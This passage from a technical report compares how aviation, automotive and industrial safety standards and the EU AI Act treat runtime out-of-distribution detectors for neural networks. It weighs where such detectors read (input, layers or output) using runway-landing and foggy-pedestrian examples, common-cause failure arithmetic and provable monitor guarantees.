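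This is the only place in these parts of the guidance where EASA links where a monitor reads from to a particular response. The approach is optional, because the paper lists it among means that applicants "may" use. EASA adds that the mitigation may need to be independent of the constituent, which would be hard to achieve with a detector that relies on the network's own activations.

Mitigation can make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. Even with a detector, a team must still analyze what a wrong position would do to the aircraft. The landing system also needs a backup that works without the camera, which is a problem when the camera is already serving as the backup.

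### Does EASA ask for a monitor inside the network?

Valentin and colleagues read the concept paper as setting three targets for monitoring: the input, the output and the network's internal "situation representation". For the third, they cite objectives HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05, which they propose to meet with a monitor that reads the landing network's activations.

In HF-01, EASA asks for a system with "the ability to build its own individual situation representation". EASA defines the term as a collection of information about the surroundings, the system and the person using it, which the system processes to project what will happen next. EASA chose the term as the machine equivalent of a pilot's situation awareness, to avoid attributing awareness to a machine. The suggested way to meet HF-01 concerns access to enough aircraft data over a long enough time and enough computing power to process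 it, and doesn't involve activations or layers.

The other two objectives are even further from network internals. HF-03 is about a shared understanding between the crew and the system, and EASA wants the system to change its picture of the situation when the user asks. Under HF-05, the system should detect when a busy pilot has become fixed on a poor plan and argue for a better one.

All three objectives come from the guidance on human-AI teaming, and EASA states that they apply to Level 2B. A Level 1 system assists a person who makes and carries out the decisions. A Level 2 system can act under human oversight. In 2B, the upper half of that level, the person and the system work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go. EASA gives a virtual co-pilot as an example. These objectives would probably not apply to a network that only marks the corners of a runway for other software,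 because it does not work with a person in this way.

EASA's section on explainability for developers, certifiers and accident investigators provides a better case for looking inside the network. In EXP-03, EASA asks applicants to identify methods that meet those people's needs, such as visualising activations. It also wants learning assurance to open the "AI black box" as far as practicable. This guidance supports studying a network's layers during development or after an incident, but doesn't require monitoring them in flight. A monitor that reads the layers may still be good evidence, but its makers would have to argue for it under the objectives on input and confidence.

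### From guidance to rules

EASA writes that Issue 02 "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and the document's objectives use "should" throughout. EASA can still bring the material into an individual project, for example through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how EASA and an applicant will deal with a special issue. The team building the landing system could therefore, in practice, have to meet an objective on monitoring to get approval long before that objective became a general rule.

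On 10 November 2025, EASA began turning the concept paper into rules by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act. The consultation was to last three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

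EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, sets out the plan behind the proposal. The plan covers a general framework, accepted ways to comply with it, changes to the rules for the aviation domains that the AI Act identifies, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes. EASA bases the whole task on Issue 02, so the monitoring objectives in that concept paper are the likely starting point for any requirements for detectors in the new specifications. The wording can still change between a concept paper, a proposal and a final rule.

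The notice is a proposal, so it does not require anyone to install a detector or take its readings at a particular point. Even a finished general framework would have to be connected to the rules under which EASA certifies aircraft. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA leaves that step to a second notice, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) gives 2026 as the planned year. The regulations EASA intends to amend include the one on initial airworthiness, which governs the approval of new aircraft designs.

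The main publication of 2026 so far is another concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for ten weeks of comments ending on 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference in September, lists the first notice and Proposed Issue 03 among the agency's recent work, but no second notice. So an applicant in autumn 2026 has a guidance paper from 2024, a draft successor and a proposed set of specifications, and still has to agree the details of monitoring with the agency.

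### The joint industry standard and the FAA

Industry committees wrote DO-178C, and regulators accepted it afterwards. The aviation industry hopes to follow the same process for machine learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the US-based standards organisation SAE International has been writing a single document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, was already working during the first EASA and Daedalean project in 2019 and 2020.

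In its concept paper, EASA relies on industry standards to define the parameters of the operational design domain, and on this committee in particular to refine the methods for checking data quality. Both affect detectors, because a monitor can't test a limit that nobody has defined. In March 2024 EASA still described the committee's standard as in progress. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 doesn't mention it, but that isn't strong evidence of its status, because the paper lists only EASA's own documents. Developers can check with SAE or EUROCAE whether a final edition exists. Even a published standard would not by itself require anyone to fit a detector, because, like DO-178C, it would depend on regulators' acceptance for its force.

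In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA says it wants to work within existing certification rules as far as possible, begin with lower-risk uses and draw on industry standards. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. A frozen landing network is learned AI, but a detector that adapts its threshold during flight could count as learning AI.

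The roadmap guides the agency's own work and sets no technical objectives for applicants. It has no counterpart to EXP-05 or EXP-06, and it doesn't require a detector or specify a reading point. A developer who wants approval in the United States has to agree with the FAA on the evidence for each project. EASA's objectives could serve as a first draft, but the FAA would be free to ask for something else.

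## What do road-vehicle and industrial standards require?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three safety documents that matter for neural networks in cars. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a bug. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but meets conditions it can't handle. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to components that use AI.

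None of these standards is law, and ISO charges for the full texts. The Publicly Available Specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), costs 227 Swiss francs on ISO's sales page. This section therefore relies on two free accounts from industry to describe the two older standards. One is *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, from the chipmaker Qualcomm (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). The other is *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025).

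To see what each of the three documents covers, suppose an automated car is driving through a town in fog. Its camera network misses a pedestrian on a crossing, and the car doesn't brake.

### Malfunctions and limits of the design

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard that a malfunction could cause on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
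- Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter.
- Controllability runs from C0 (easy to avoid) to C3 (hard or impossible to avoid).

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce the official table, which amounts to adding the ratings, provided that none is zero. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives QM (quality management), which means ISO 26262 adds no special safety requirements.

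Hitting a pedestrian at speed has severity S3. A car in town meets pedestrians constantly, so exposure is E4. If nobody in the car is watching the road, nobody can step in, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. If a supervising driver could normally brake in time, controllability falls to C2 and the level falls to ASIL C.

The level determines how much work the developers must do. According to Scholz and colleagues, hardware at higher levels must meet limits on failure rates. They report no numerical target for software, where developers apply methods such as coding guidelines, static analysis and fault injection. These measures would help if the camera had frozen or a memory fault had changed the network's weights. In the fog, however, the camera recorded the scene accurately and the computer ran the trained network correctly. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*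 (2017) noted that the standard did not address the particular features of machine-learned software, and Scholz and colleagues still report that it leaves out failures caused by inadequate data.

ISO 21448 covers the case of a network that can't find people in images washed out by fog. Under the standard, this inability is a functional insufficiency, and fog is the triggering condition that exposes it. Engineers have to assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation is.

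This rule catches hazards that ISO 26262 lets through. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard arises when the car is on a similar road next to a motorway, wrongly locates itself on the motorway, and offers the feature. They rate it S2, E2 and C2. The total of 6 means QM under ISO 26262, so a team using only that standard would stop there, but ISO 21448 requires a risk assessment for the same ratings.

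The assessment needs an acceptance criterion, for example that the car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Developers then turn this criterion into targets for particular scenarios. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres.

If the risk in fog is too high, the developers can train the network on more foggy pictures, add a radar, or exclude thick fog from the operational design domain. The last option works only if the car has a detector that recognises when the fog is too thick. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that if this detector is itself learned, it will also make mistakes, which could threaten the safety of the whole system.

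ISO 21448 also separates hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they don't. Fog is a known scenario, so a team can build a specific check for it and test it on foggy roads. A general OOD detector is more useful for scenarios that nobody thought to list, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume.

### From the missed pedestrian back to the training data

ISO/PAS 8800 also describes what causes errors in an AI component. As Scholz and colleagues explain it, a flaw in development weakens a safety-related property of the network, such as robustness, which leads to wrong outputs. In the fog example, the training set may have contained few pictures of people in fog, so the network was bad at detecting them.

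Developers cannot trace requirements to code in a learned network, so they write requirements for the network and link each one to requirements for the data. For example, using invented figures, a team might require the network to find 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres when visibility is 100 metres, and link this to a requirement for 5,000 labelled pedestrians under those conditions. A reviewer can follow the link in either direction, which replaces some of the missing tracing to code.

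The document is much less specific about what is good enough. In its introduction, ISO explains that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on products or processes, so the document concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. In the example, the goal "as safe as a human driver" is not enough to derive the 99%.

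The ISO document covers monitoring in a clause on measures during operation, which include technical safety measures, collecting data from the field, and approving a retrained model again before it returns to the road. A draft from August 2024 also had a section headed "Out of distribution data and its mitigation", in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. None of the headings specifies whether a detector should read the input, the layers or the output. A rule on this is unlikely, because ISO states that the document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

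Applicants therefore have to write the monitoring requirement themselves. Abbaspour and colleagues wrote one for the module that decides whether the car is on a suitable road. The module must calculate a confidence score at least five times a second and, if the score falls below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 milliseconds. The team chose this threshold on the module's own output as a demonstration, and another team could meet the same need by checking the input.

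*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes the document as directly confronting OOD inputs, and presents its own monitor as a contribution to the clauses on operation. The document's headings don't support claims that strong. Since 10 February 2026, ISO's catalogue has listed the 2024 edition as due for revision, so the wording may change.

### Which standard covers the detector itself?

A detector is also a component, and how it works determines which standard applies. According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, ISO/PAS 8800 covers trained models and the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 covers ordinary components, even those inside an AI system, such as the code that resizes a picture.

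A fog check that compares average brightness and edges with fixed limits would be ordinary software. An autoencoder is a trained model, and ISO explicitly includes AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so the autoencoder's developers would need data requirements, a safety analysis and an assurance argument for it as well as for the network it monitors.

A box monitor is harder to classify because its comparisons are ordinary code, but its ranges come from training images and apply to a trained network's activations. The developers would have to agree on its status with their assessor.

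### When can two parts share a requirement?

ISO 26262 lets developers split a safety requirement between two elements and develop one or both to a lower automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Each element must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent that no single cause can disable both and a failure in one cannot cause the other to fail.

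Suppose a camera network and a radar unit can each make the car brake for a pedestrian, and the team develops each to level B. If both draw power through the same fuse, one blown fuse disables both, so the split is invalid. The team has to look for such shared causes of failure and show that it has removed them.

The split into D and QM seems to suit neural networks well, because the network would need only ordinary quality management while a simple monitor had to meet the full requirement. (EASA does not currently allow this kind of reduction inside AI components.) Skoglund and colleagues describe such a monitor for an electric car's battery. A learned model estimates the battery's charge level, and a conventional monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to dangerous overheating.

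They add the condition that the monitor must be able to intervene for every way the complex component can fail. Otherwise, the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements. Even in the battery example, the team makes the learned component responsible for some failures, such as an estimate stuck at a plausible value.

Pedestrian detection is much harder to guard in this way. A temperature reading shows overheating directly, but no simple measurement shows that a network has overlooked a person. The fog check would catch misses caused by fog but not those caused by unusual clothing. A more general OOD detector would cover more cases, but it could not meet an ASIL D requirement alone if it missed as many errors as the runway monitors did.

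### Monitoring at several levels of the car

Scholz and colleagues combine the three documents into one development process and propose monitors at three levels. At the component level, OOD detection, confidence estimates and plausibility checks on sensor data catch problems near the network. At the system level, a monitor compares the network's output with expected behaviour and can switch to a backup. At the vehicle level, software checks whether the car is still inside its operational design domain and manages the change to a safe mode.

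In the fog, a component-level detector might flag the pale camera image, while a system-level check might find that the radar detects an object where the camera network detects none. The vehicle-level software would then slow the car or hand control to the driver. These levels describe where a monitor belongs in the car's architecture. A component-level detector could still read the network's input, layers or output.

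The same team tested component-level detectors on a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor. The network takes only four numbers as input, two currents and two voltages, so input size should not have been an obstacle. The team disturbed these numbers in several ways, such as adding noise or a constant offset, and wanted the detectors to raise an alarm when the disturbance pushed the network's error past its tolerance of 3°.

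None of the four input-reading methods, two based on distance and two on density, fully met the team's criteria for noisy, scaled, delayed or offset readings. A simplified distance worked best for noise and scaling, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for delays, and a histogram method for offsets. The detectors also missed short dropouts and frozen values, which the team accepted because the network handled them. The team recommends combining OOD detection with other checks at the system level. Simple inputs evidently don't guarantee good detection, although one small test motor is weak evidence for anything larger.

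The National Academies go further than the standards and recommend that every learned component have its own novelty detector. The self-driving architecture they show has eight separate vision components, so this could require many detectors. They describe novelty detection as comparing an object's internal representation with those of known objects, which is the closest any of these documents comes to naming a reading point. They also identify feature collapse as the main weakness of this comparison.

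### Factories and process plants

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, such as emergency shutdown systems. Narrower standards derived from it include IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61511 for the process industry. The IEC sells the text, so this description relies on *AI at work* (2021) and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022).

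The standard has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), and each higher level requires a larger reduction in risk. A typical case is a robot arm that must stop when a person steps into its work area. The traditional solution is a light barrier, a beam that stops the arm when somebody interrupts it. Engineers can list the ways a light barrier can fail and calculate how often each failure is likely to happen.

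If a manufacturer replaces the barrier with a camera and a network that recognises people, steam in the factory causes the same problem as fog on the road. *AI at work* found that IEC 61508 did not address the specific features of AI, let alone those of systems that learn. A manufacturer who follows the standard therefore still needs separate evidence for the network.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is a first attempt to fill the gap. It covers three uses of AI. A network can be part of the safety function, as with the camera that stops the arm. Conventional safety functions can guard equipment that AI controls, as when a light barrier stops an arm whose movements a network plans. Engineers can also use AI to design safety functions.

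The second use is the easiest to justify because the light barrier works however badly the network performs. But this use is possible only where a conventional device can detect the danger, so the problem of the missed pedestrian remains.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into classes according to how far existing safety standards can be used to show that it is safe enough. Class I covers technology for which the existing standards are sufficient. A deep network that recognises people is unlikely to qualify, so its developers would need additional methods. TR 5469 describes such methods but, as a technical report, does not require any of them.

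Its successor is a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The proposal for Part 2 covers guidance on the same three uses, and Part 3 will contain worked examples. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft must pass a later ballot before publication, so a manufacturer planning a detector around that draft would have been working from a text that could change.

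### An argument in place of a checklist

Engineers determine a system's integrity level and look up the measures it requires. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that this approach hardly works for machine learning and propose assurance cases instead. Years of experience support the measures for ordinary software, but nobody has a comparable list of measures that would make a neural network safe enough for ASIL D or SIL 3.

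UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. According to the National Academies, the case covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigations.

For the car in the fog, one claim might be that the car slows down before the fog is thick enough to hide a pedestrian. The evidence could include the detector's miss rate on foggy roads and the car's stopping distance. The argument has to connect the evidence to the claim, for instance by showing that the alarm comes early enough for the car to stop within the distance at which the network can still detect pedestrians. A reviewer could then ask what happens if fog forms suddenly or a dirty lens makes the detector less sensitive.

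Developers can therefore choose where the detector reads, but they have to defend the choice. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) suggest a useful way to do so in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. Training data contain unwritten assumptions about the conditions a system will meet, and an OOD detector can check during operation whether these still hold. A safety case could state such an assumption explicitly, such as that the car will not meet fog thicker than any in the training images, and name the detector as the means of checking it.

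### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, unlike the standards, is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The systems must also withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings as far as possible. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. An OOD detector that triggers a fail-safe response would fit this provision, but the Act doesn't require one.

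Article 14 also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor it and notice anomalies. An alarm could help them, but here too the Act does not specify a method.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The first date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The second applies to AI in products that already need safety approval under certain EU laws.

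Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains, which the EU approves under separate laws, so the car in the fog won't become subject to it on either date. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI under those laws, which is why EASA is drafting AI rules for aviation.

### The documents side by side

ISO and IEC sell most of their documents, so the entries for those documents are based on the published accounts, previews and summaries named above. "None stated" means these sources don't specify a reading point.

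| Document | Force | What it asks of a learned component | Runtime or OOD monitoring | Reading point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Nothing specific to learning; it covers the hardware and ordinary software around the network | Runtime checks on sensors; OOD not mentioned | None stated |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Evidence that the risk from its insufficiencies is acceptable | Monitoring after release | None stated |
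| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary, due for revision | Safety requirements linked to data, and an assurance argument | Both; OOD data has a heading in the draft's informative annex | None stated |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary | Nothing specific to learning | OOD not mentioned | None stated |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Informative report | Classification by use and technology, then a choice of methods | Conventional safety functions that guard AI | None stated |
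| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 in draft in April 2026 | Guidance on the same three uses | Conventional safety functions that guard AI | None stated |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A safety case with evidence for every claim | Left to the safety case | None stated |
| EU AI Act | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout its life | Human monitoring for anomalies; OOD not mentioned | None |

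## Which reading points are easiest to certify?

A safety case that relies on a detector needs evidence for the detector as well as for the network. Five criteria largely determine how hard that evidence is to produce: whether engineers can state the detector's requirement in terms that others can check; whether the detector can still work when the network fails; whether anyone can verify its logic, by review or by proof; whether it finishes in time and can act before the network runs; and whether its developers must rebuild it whenever they retrain the network.

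### A limit on roll and a limit on a neuron

The landing system could reject a frame if the aircraft's roll angle is outside ±10°, or if activation 212 in the last hidden layer is outside −1.3 to 4.7 (invented numbers). Each rule takes only two comparisons in code, but a pilot can dispute the roll limit, for instance by asking whether a gusty approach would exceed it, and a test engineer can check it by tilting the sensor. The only justification for the limits on activation 212 is that the training pictures stayed inside them. Dario and colleagues call rules of this kind opaque and uninformative for system safety.

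A limit on average brightness falls in between. Brightness has a physical meaning, but the limit still comes from the training pictures.

How easy a monitor at the output is to certify depends on its method. Engineers can derive a limit on the runway's width in pixels from geometry, but a threshold on the energy score means little to them. *Taming Silent Failures* proposes monitors based on written requirements. Engineers express each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how signals may change over time, and a generator turns it into monitoring code. For landing, the requirement might be that within two nautical miles of the runway, the box the network draws around it never disappears for more than half a second. The paper contrasts these monitors with OOD detectors, which depend on the model and dataset and give no deterministic guarantee tied to a requirement. However,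 a monitor that checks only this requirement would miss an error in which the network steadily draws the box around the taxiway instead.

Practitioners also find this criterion hard. In the interviews reported in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), one obstacle was that nobody could produce a failure model, a description of how a learned component goes wrong. The relation between a network's confidence and its correctness was also unclear. Teams therefore often relied on monitors without machine learning. One interviewee objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead". The objection is fair, because a simple monitor can take over a requirement only if someone can write it down.

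### When one cause defeats both

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes the network and its detector fail together. Suppose the network is wrong on a share e of frames. A share b of those errors has a cause that also blinds the detector, and the detector misses a share m of the rest. The share of frames with an undetected error is then

u = e [b + (1 − b) m]

If e is 1%, m is 10% and there are no common causes, u is 0.1%. If half the errors have a common cause, u rises to 0.55%. Reducing m to zero would still leave u at 0.5%, so past a certain point a better score or threshold hardly reduces u.

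Research on monitors for conventional software has a related measure called checker coverage. Guerin and colleagues point out that it treats each output as a success or a failure and assumes that this alone determines the hazard. A runway corner misplaced by three pixels and a box drawn around the taxiway would each count as one failure.

A detector that reads a network's layers inherently shares some causes of failure with the network. Suppose the network never learned to represent the crosses painted on a closed runway, so they produce the same activations as ordinary markings. The network reports a usable runway, and the detector finds nothing unusual in the activations. Li and colleagues call the resulting errors irreducible. Output scores such as energy have the same weakness because the network computes its logits from those activations. An output check avoids this weakness only if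 it uses outside information, such as the runway's known width and an independent distance measurement.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) calls for a learned component and its monitor to be independent, as ISO 26262 does for two elements that share a requirement. A detector that reads a layer can't be fully independent, because its input is the network's activations. Dario and colleagues say this kind of dependence is why their box monitor did so badly on corrupted images.

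A separate network that reads the picture, such as an autoencoder, has its own weights. An unlucky training run for the landing network therefore doesn't affect it, but the training data can still be a common cause. Hodge and colleagues trace gaps in a network to missing or wrong data and to insufficient or wrong learning. These causes affect an autoencoder differently:

- If the data contain no closed runways, the autoencoder ought to reconstruct one badly and raise an alarm. It may fail to do so if it has learned general patterns, such as lines on tarmac, that also fit painted crosses.
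- If the data contain closed runways that somebody labelled as open, the landing network learns to accept them and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct them. Neither gives a warning.
- If the data are sound but the landing network failed to learn from part of them, the autoencoder's own learning may be fine. It still raises no alarm, because the picture is familiar.

A large pre-trained model is more independent because it was trained on different data. But Hodge and colleagues warn that it may have seen the supposedly unfamiliar test examples during training, which would make its test results hard to trust.

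The camera can also be a common cause of failure. If it freezes on a clear frame, the picture's brightness and edges look normal, and the network may place the box correctly for a position the aircraft has already left. A detector that scores single pictures would miss this fault. A rule that flags identical successive frames would catch it, and the roll limit would keep working because it uses a different sensor.

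### What a proof can establish

A reviewer can read the roll check in a minute, and a tester can run it at 9.9°, 10° and 10.1°. The comparisons in a box monitor are almost as easy to verify, but verifying them shows only that the code compares activations with the stored ranges correctly. It is harder to show that an alarm, or the lack of one, indicates whether the input is out of distribution.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) offers a limited guarantee of this kind. Its monitor records which activations in a layer are on and which are off for the training pictures, and raises an alarm at a new pattern. Developers can set it to accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few places. An alarm proves that none of the recorded training pictures produced that pattern or one within the allowed difference. The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram,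 a compact structure that in practice handles about 200 activations. The landing network has 384 per patch, so developers would have to select the most influential ones.

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tried monitors of this kind on a laboratory race track, where tiny changes in lighting could cause false alarms. To reduce these, his algorithm calculates, for each training input, the lowest and highest value that each monitored activation could take if every input value changed by up to Δ. The monitor then accepts that whole interval instead of a single value.

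Suppose one activation is h = 2x₁ − x₂, so a training input of (0.5, 0.3) gives h = 0.7. With Δ = 0.1, x₁ can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4, so h can range from 0.4 to 1.0. If a new input gives h = 1.1, it must differ from this training input by more than 0.1 in x₁ or x₂. Cheng proves that whenever the monitor raises an alarm, every training input differs from the new one by more than Δ in at least one value.

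Cheng's theorem limits false alarms near the training data but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect anything new. For example, the input (0.9, 0.9) is far from the training input but gives h = 0.9, which the monitor accepts.

In a preliminary test, Cheng's network steered a vehicle by predicting waypoints from images. Widening the monitor's ranges cut its false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 20 frames per second, it would raise a false alarm every 40 seconds on average instead of every eight. It detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. But some other monitors with no false alarms raised only a few warnings, so a low false-alarm rate is not enough evidence by itself.

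The guarantee also covers fewer pictures than it seems to. Moving a runway sideways by a few pixels changes some pixel values by far more than a small Δ, so an almost identical view can fall outside the guarantee. A larger Δ widens the ranges and lets the monitor accept more foreign pictures. The calculated intervals can also be wider than necessary. If two activations both equal x and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. Cheng's method lets developers apply Δ to a later layer, so this excess width builds up over fewer layers. The guarantee then covers similar activations instead of similar pictures, and feature collapse can give very different pictures similar activations.

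Other proofs start from an OOD image. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) calculates an upper limit on the network's confidence for every image within a small distance of a given OOD image, and trains the network to lower that limit. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) gives the same kind of guarantee without reducing accuracy on normal images, but does not cover normal images that an attacker has altered. Both methods require training the network, so a team can't simply add them to a network that is already approved. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a certificate that works for any network architecture and needs no additional training.

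For the landing system, such a certificate could show that no tiny change to one photograph of a digger on the runway would raise the network's confidence above, say, 0.3. It wouldn't cover the same digger seen a second later, when most of the pixels have changed. Proving that a detector catches every novel picture would first require a mathematical definition of which pictures are novel.

A monitor that rejects every input is easy to prove safe, but *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that it makes the network useless. The paper suggests a statistical guarantee with two parts: how confidently the monitor can classify an input as safe or unsafe, and how likely a future input is to allow such a confident classification. The second part matters because it keeps a developer from achieving safety by constantly rejecting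 inputs.

### Deadlines and retraining

A certifier needs to know the longest time a detector can take, because an average can hide an occasional late alarm. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case. The worst case is easier to analyse for methods that take the same number of steps for every frame of a given size, such as calculating average brightness or running an ordinary autoencoder. A nearest-neighbour search can take longer for some inputs if it uses shortcuts to avoid checking every stored example.

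Speeding up a detector also changes what has to be tested. Yuhas and colleagues cut one detector's response time by 37.5% with a 3.5% loss of AUROC, and another's by 51.2% with a 0.7% loss. They had to replace an activation function that one chip didn't support and recalibrate a detector after converting its weights to 8-bit numbers, so test results for the original detector would not have been sufficient evidence for the version on the vehicle.

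Only a detector that reads the input can act before the network runs, which allows the simple claim that the network never processes a frame outside stated limits. This claim matters most if the network carries information from one frame to the next, because a frame rejected after processing may still affect later outputs.

The reading points differ more clearly in how much work they need after the network is retrained. If the team retrains the landing network on the same pictures from a different random starting point, the roll limit and the brightness range stay valid. Activation 212 may now respond to something else, so a detector that reads the layer's activations needs new ranges, a new threshold and new tests. A threshold on energy also needs checking, but a geometric rule about the runway's width does not. If the team adds new pictures as well, it also has to refit the brightness range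 and retrain any autoencoder.

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) notes that companies that integrate a learned component often have no access to its training data, architecture or weights. An aircraft manufacturer in this position could set a limit on the aircraft's roll by itself, but it would need the supplier's help to build a detector that reads the network's layers, and again each time the component is updated.

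### A layer-reading monitor that people can inspect

Valentin and colleagues try to answer the main objection to layer-reading detectors, that nobody can interpret what they measure. Their landing network is DINOv2-S, a vision transformer pretrained on general photographs. They fine-tuned it to find the four corners of a runway in LARD 2.0 pictures, assuming that an earlier stage had cropped each picture around the runway.

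The last step of the network is deliberately small, with only about 1,500 weights. For each corner, it scores every patch using a weighted sum of the patch's 384 activations, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the patches' positions in proportion to those shares. Because this step is so small, the layers that produce the activations must do nearly all the work of recognising a runway. On test pictures, the median corner error was 1.9 pixels, and the mean was 4.4 because a minority of pictures had much larger errors.

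A single activation rarely corresponds to one recognisable thing. The team therefore assumed that concepts correspond to directions (fixed combinations of activations) and that each patch contains only a few concepts. The K-SVD algorithm found 512 of these directions, called features here, and described each patch with at most eight. It alternates between choosing features for each patch and adjusting the features to fit better. The resulting descriptions reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the activations.

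The team then sorted the features into content and style. LARD 2.0 draws on two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery, which all show runways but look different. A feature that is active equally often in all four probably represents something about runways, while one that is active mainly in a single source probably represents its colours or textures. For each feature, the team divided the standard deviation of the four activity rates by their mean. For example, invented rates of 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% give 0.14, while rates of 0%, 0%, 1% and 19% give 1.62. The team classed the half of the features with the lowest values as content.

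In selected examples, content features responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and style features responded to textures and rendering faults. The team also estimated how much the final step relies on each feature, and attributed 82% of the total to content. This figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because a network trained without the general photographs scored 80%, although its median error was 3.2 pixels. The estimate also rises with how often a feature is active, and common features may be more likely to count as content. Calculating the same figure for random final weights would show how much of the 82% comes from training.

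The runtime monitor checks whether enough of the right features are present. It averages the patches using the same shares as the network, describes the average with at most eight features, and calculates

p = σ(b + Σ βⱼ aⱼ)

The term aⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if not, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. The team required b to be zero or negative and every weight βⱼ to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore leans towards rejection by default, and each feature it finds can only make acceptance more likely. Suppose b = −3 and three runway features have weights of 2, 1.5 and 1. If all three are present, p is 0.82. If only the first is present, p is 0.27.

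At one setting, a penalty on the weights left about 34 of the 512 features, and 78% of those were content features. Leaving all four runway corners out of a crop makes the task impossible, and the monitor distinguished such crops from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

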